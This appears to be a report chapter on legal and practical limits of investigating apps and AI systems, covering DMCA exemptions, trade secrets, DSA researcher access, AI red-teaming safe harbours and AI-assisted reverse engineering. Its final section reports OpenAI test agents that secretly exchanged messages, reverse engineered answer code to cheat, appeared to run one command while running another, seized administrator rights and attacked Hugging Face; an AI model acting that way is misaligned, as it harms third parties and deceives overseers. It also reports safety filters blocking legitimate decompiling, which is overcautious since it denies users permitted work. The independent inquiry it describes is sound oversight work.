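The next Section 1201 exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. In October 2026, the Register of Copyrights announced plans to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will need new evidence (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The Office grouped that exemption and the proposals for new or wider ones into ten classes, with first comments due on 7 December. The planned renewals include the exemption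 for security research (Gayed, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, 2026). Gayed names six of the ten classes, and none of the six is for AI research. One would let people remove smart-television software that recognises what they are watching.

Companies have tried to apply section 1201 to automated queries. Google sued SerpApi, which collects Google's search results and sells access to them. A judge dismissed the case in July 2026 but allowed Google to refile, according to a post collected in Techdirt's *dmca 1201*. If a court later accepts Google's argument, an investigator who gets past a website's defences against bots could face the same claim.

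### Publishing the findings

It is usually lawful to learn a secret by studying a product on the market. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) does not count reverse engineering as an improper way of learning a secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016) also allows people to take apart and test products, though a contract can sometimes rule this out. The directive makes exceptions for journalism and for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. An employee's leaked document is riskier to publish than decompiled code, because the employee may have broken a duty of confidence.

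The risk of a defamation claim depends largely on whether an investigator's wording goes beyond the evidence. "The app contains code that reads contacts" is much easier to defend than "the lender spies on its customers' friends". Human Rights Watch named Megvii on the basis of code that had never worked, and The Next Web described code whose use was unknown as "access" to 100 million devices.

A company can also sue over how investigators gathered their data. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts for reports on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2024, writing that X's aim was to punish the group for its speech. The group still had to pay lawyers before it won. A 2024 EU directive requires courts to be able to dismiss clearly unfounded claims of this kind early, but it covers only civil cases with a cross-border element.

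### Data access under the Digital Services Act

The EU has also given researchers a right to some platforms' data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers, including those at nonprofits, can ask for data that is already public on the service. Since October 2025, vetted researchers have also been able to request internal data to study systemic risks. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. A national regulator decides on each request, and the platform can ask for changes if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

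In December 2025, the Commission fined X 120 million euros in its first decision of this kind under the Act. One of the three violations was obstructing researchers. X's terms prohibited even eligible researchers from scraping public data, and its application process created further barriers. The other two violations concerned X's paid verification badges and its advert library. Two months earlier, the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too difficult for researchers to get public data.

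This right could help answer the fourth of the six questions, what the server does with the data, because internal records can show it directly. A newsroom without an academic partner cannot normally use the vetted route. The Act covers a chatbot only if it is part of a designated service, as Grok is on X, or the Commission designates it separately. A lender's assistant would be far too small to be designated.

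### The companies' case and the safe harbour proposal

Companies have serious reasons for restricting what outsiders do with their systems. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack sends the same request as an attacker, and the company cannot see the motive behind it. If the company had to allow such requests from anyone who claimed to be a researcher, attackers would make the same claim.

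Researchers can also misuse personal data. In 2014, the academic Aleksandr Kogan collected Facebook users' data through a personality quiz and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected, and in 2019 it agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty in the privacy case that followed. After a penalty like that, a company has good reason to be careful with other researchers.

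AI developers have more to lose, because an outsider can copy part of a product by querying it. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used API access to recover training data and to distil models, that is, to train new models on their answers. A developer could spend years on a model and see a competitor reproduce much of its ability for a fraction of the price. OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs after researchers extracted part of their models.

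The case for restricting outside testing is strongest for tests that resemble attacks and for very large numbers of queries. It is much weaker for an analyst comparing how a lender treats two groups of applicants, because a few thousand questions about loans would give a competitor little to train a model on, and invented applicants have no privacy to protect.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who tested its models in good faith and followed its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for this work. Because companies might favour friendly researchers, an independent body such as a university could vet applicants, and suspended researchers could appeal.

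Vetting researchers addresses much of the security concern, but it can undermine an audit because the company learns which accounts are theirs and can treat them differently. A legal safe harbour avoids this problem by letting researchers stay anonymous until they publish, although the company may close their accounts before then.

Some companies have since accepted parts of the idea. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 Code of Practice promise to give a number of outside evaluators free access, and not to retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules. These promises concern systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so they would not protect someone who tests a chatbot for bias in lending. In January 2026, HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research, but it protects researchers only from companies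 that choose to adopt it. Disclose.io (2026), in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of the ten American state bills it examined.

### AI agents that read code

Reading decompiled code used to take much of an investigator's budget. Cure53 spent ten days on the Xinjiang police app and fifteen on "Study the Great Nation". By late 2026, AI agents could do a large part of this work.

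Researchers at the security company Intezer had AI agents rebuild the source code of three programs: Slack, Apple's file manager Finder, and a piece of malware called TinyTurla-NG. *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the rebuilt Slack worked well enough for the team to add an autocomplete feature. For the malware, the agents wrote about 3,100 lines of code. A comparison tool matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions with functions in the copy and rated the two programs 92.8% similar in structure. The researchers checked separately whether the functions behaved alike. The rebuilt Finder still had gaps, including in how it handled files stored online.

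The agents couldn't download Slack's server, so they wrote a substitute from the app's traffic and Slack's documentation. The app worked with the substitute, but the substitute contains no information about what Slack's real server does with messages. Agents make it cheaper to find out what is in the code, the first of the six questions, but they don't remove the limits on answering the fourth.

Intezer did not publish how long the work took or what it cost, so nobody can calculate the saving. Other evidence comes from users' own accounts. *'Reverse-Engineer Anything' Is the New Wild West of AI* (Koebler, 2026), an October article on the technology site 404 Media, describes a free project that lets an AI agent inspect an app without its source code and explain how a feature works. More than 342,000 people had starred it on GitHub, a site for sharing code. One user described removing 25 of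 the manufacturer's software packages from a television in an afternoon. A person who claimed to make guitar pedals wrote that he had used AI to decompile three competitors' products in 72 hours and could in theory resell them. His claim is unconfirmed, but it illustrates why manufacturers fear tools that also help investigators.

AI companies soon began blocking some of this work. Koebler's follow-up, *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (10 November 2026), reports that safety checks in Anthropic's Claude Code had stopped several people from decompiling software. OpenAI banned the account of someone who had used Codex on Samsung televisions, citing its rules on "cyber abuse", and warned or restricted other users. Koebler concluded that big AI companies were protecting other big companies. The reports do not establish that motive, since a filter meant to stop people breaking into computers could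 also block someone repairing a television. Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, said that the blocks were mostly accidental, that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and that a fix was coming.

### What small groups can afford

A small organisation can now analyse more apps than it could have paid a firm like Cure53 to examine, but it still needs someone who can check the results. If it relies on a commercial model, it may lose its account partway through an investigation. Running an open-weight model on its own computers avoids that risk and keeps the investigation private, but requires suitable hardware and someone to maintain it.

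AI tools do not reduce legal costs in the same way. *Scanning apps, off the record* (Steiner, 2022), an account of free tools for inspecting apps, advises organisations to get legal guidelines before they download anything and to have lawyers ready for complaints. The tools automate many routine checks, and groups can share results in a private tracker, which exposes reviewers to less interference. Steiner notes that iPhone apps come encrypted, so an investigator first needs a jailbroken phone, one with Apple's restrictions removed. Small groups may therefore concentrate on Android apps and learn less about the iPhone versions.

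Willison's test of Grok and the audits by Gao and colleagues show that querying can cost very little, but a lawsuit over the results could cost many thousands of times as much. A small group may benefit more from a partner with lawyers, such as a university or a large newspaper, than from better software.

### Investigation by consent

An investigator who works with the company's permission avoids most of these legal risks and can see records that no outsider could obtain, but has to accept the company's conditions. The inquiry into the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is one example.

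OpenAI had been running a test of hacking ability in which each agent was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents managed to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, and used the messages to look for ways to cheat. They quickly reverse engineered the code that generated the correct answers, but wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had got the answers. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

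The three investigators were two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. At OpenAI's request, they added one of the seven agreed questions, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' misconduct. OpenAI planned for two days of work but invited the researchers back twice, for a total of six days.

They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They could partly check whether this material was complete. OpenAI had first given them about 285 transcripts, and supplied many more after they pointed out the gaps. They also traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

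The records were less reliable evidence than an ordinary server log. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had at some point appeared to run one command while running another. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message store, agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

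The conditions limited what the inquiry could establish. OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the main model, so the researchers could not test whether it would do the same thing again. They did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how OpenAI had investigated the incident. On these matters, the public had to rely mostly on OpenAI's own report, published the same day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's admission that it had missed several warnings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. These admissions are more believable because they were damaging to OpenAI, but the outside researchers did not check them.

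OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. It allowed them to print only thirty excerpts of the agents' original reasoning, while their private version had more than 100. The researchers said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they noted in the text. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. They acknowledged that they had made some decisions about wording and redaction partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, but they stood by their conclusions.

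Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the report, calls the arrangement an excellent precedent. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, criticised OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has in American plane crash investigations, and wanted the law to require this if companies refused. California already requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues note that the definition covers mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face breach began during an evaluation and did not trigger the requirement.
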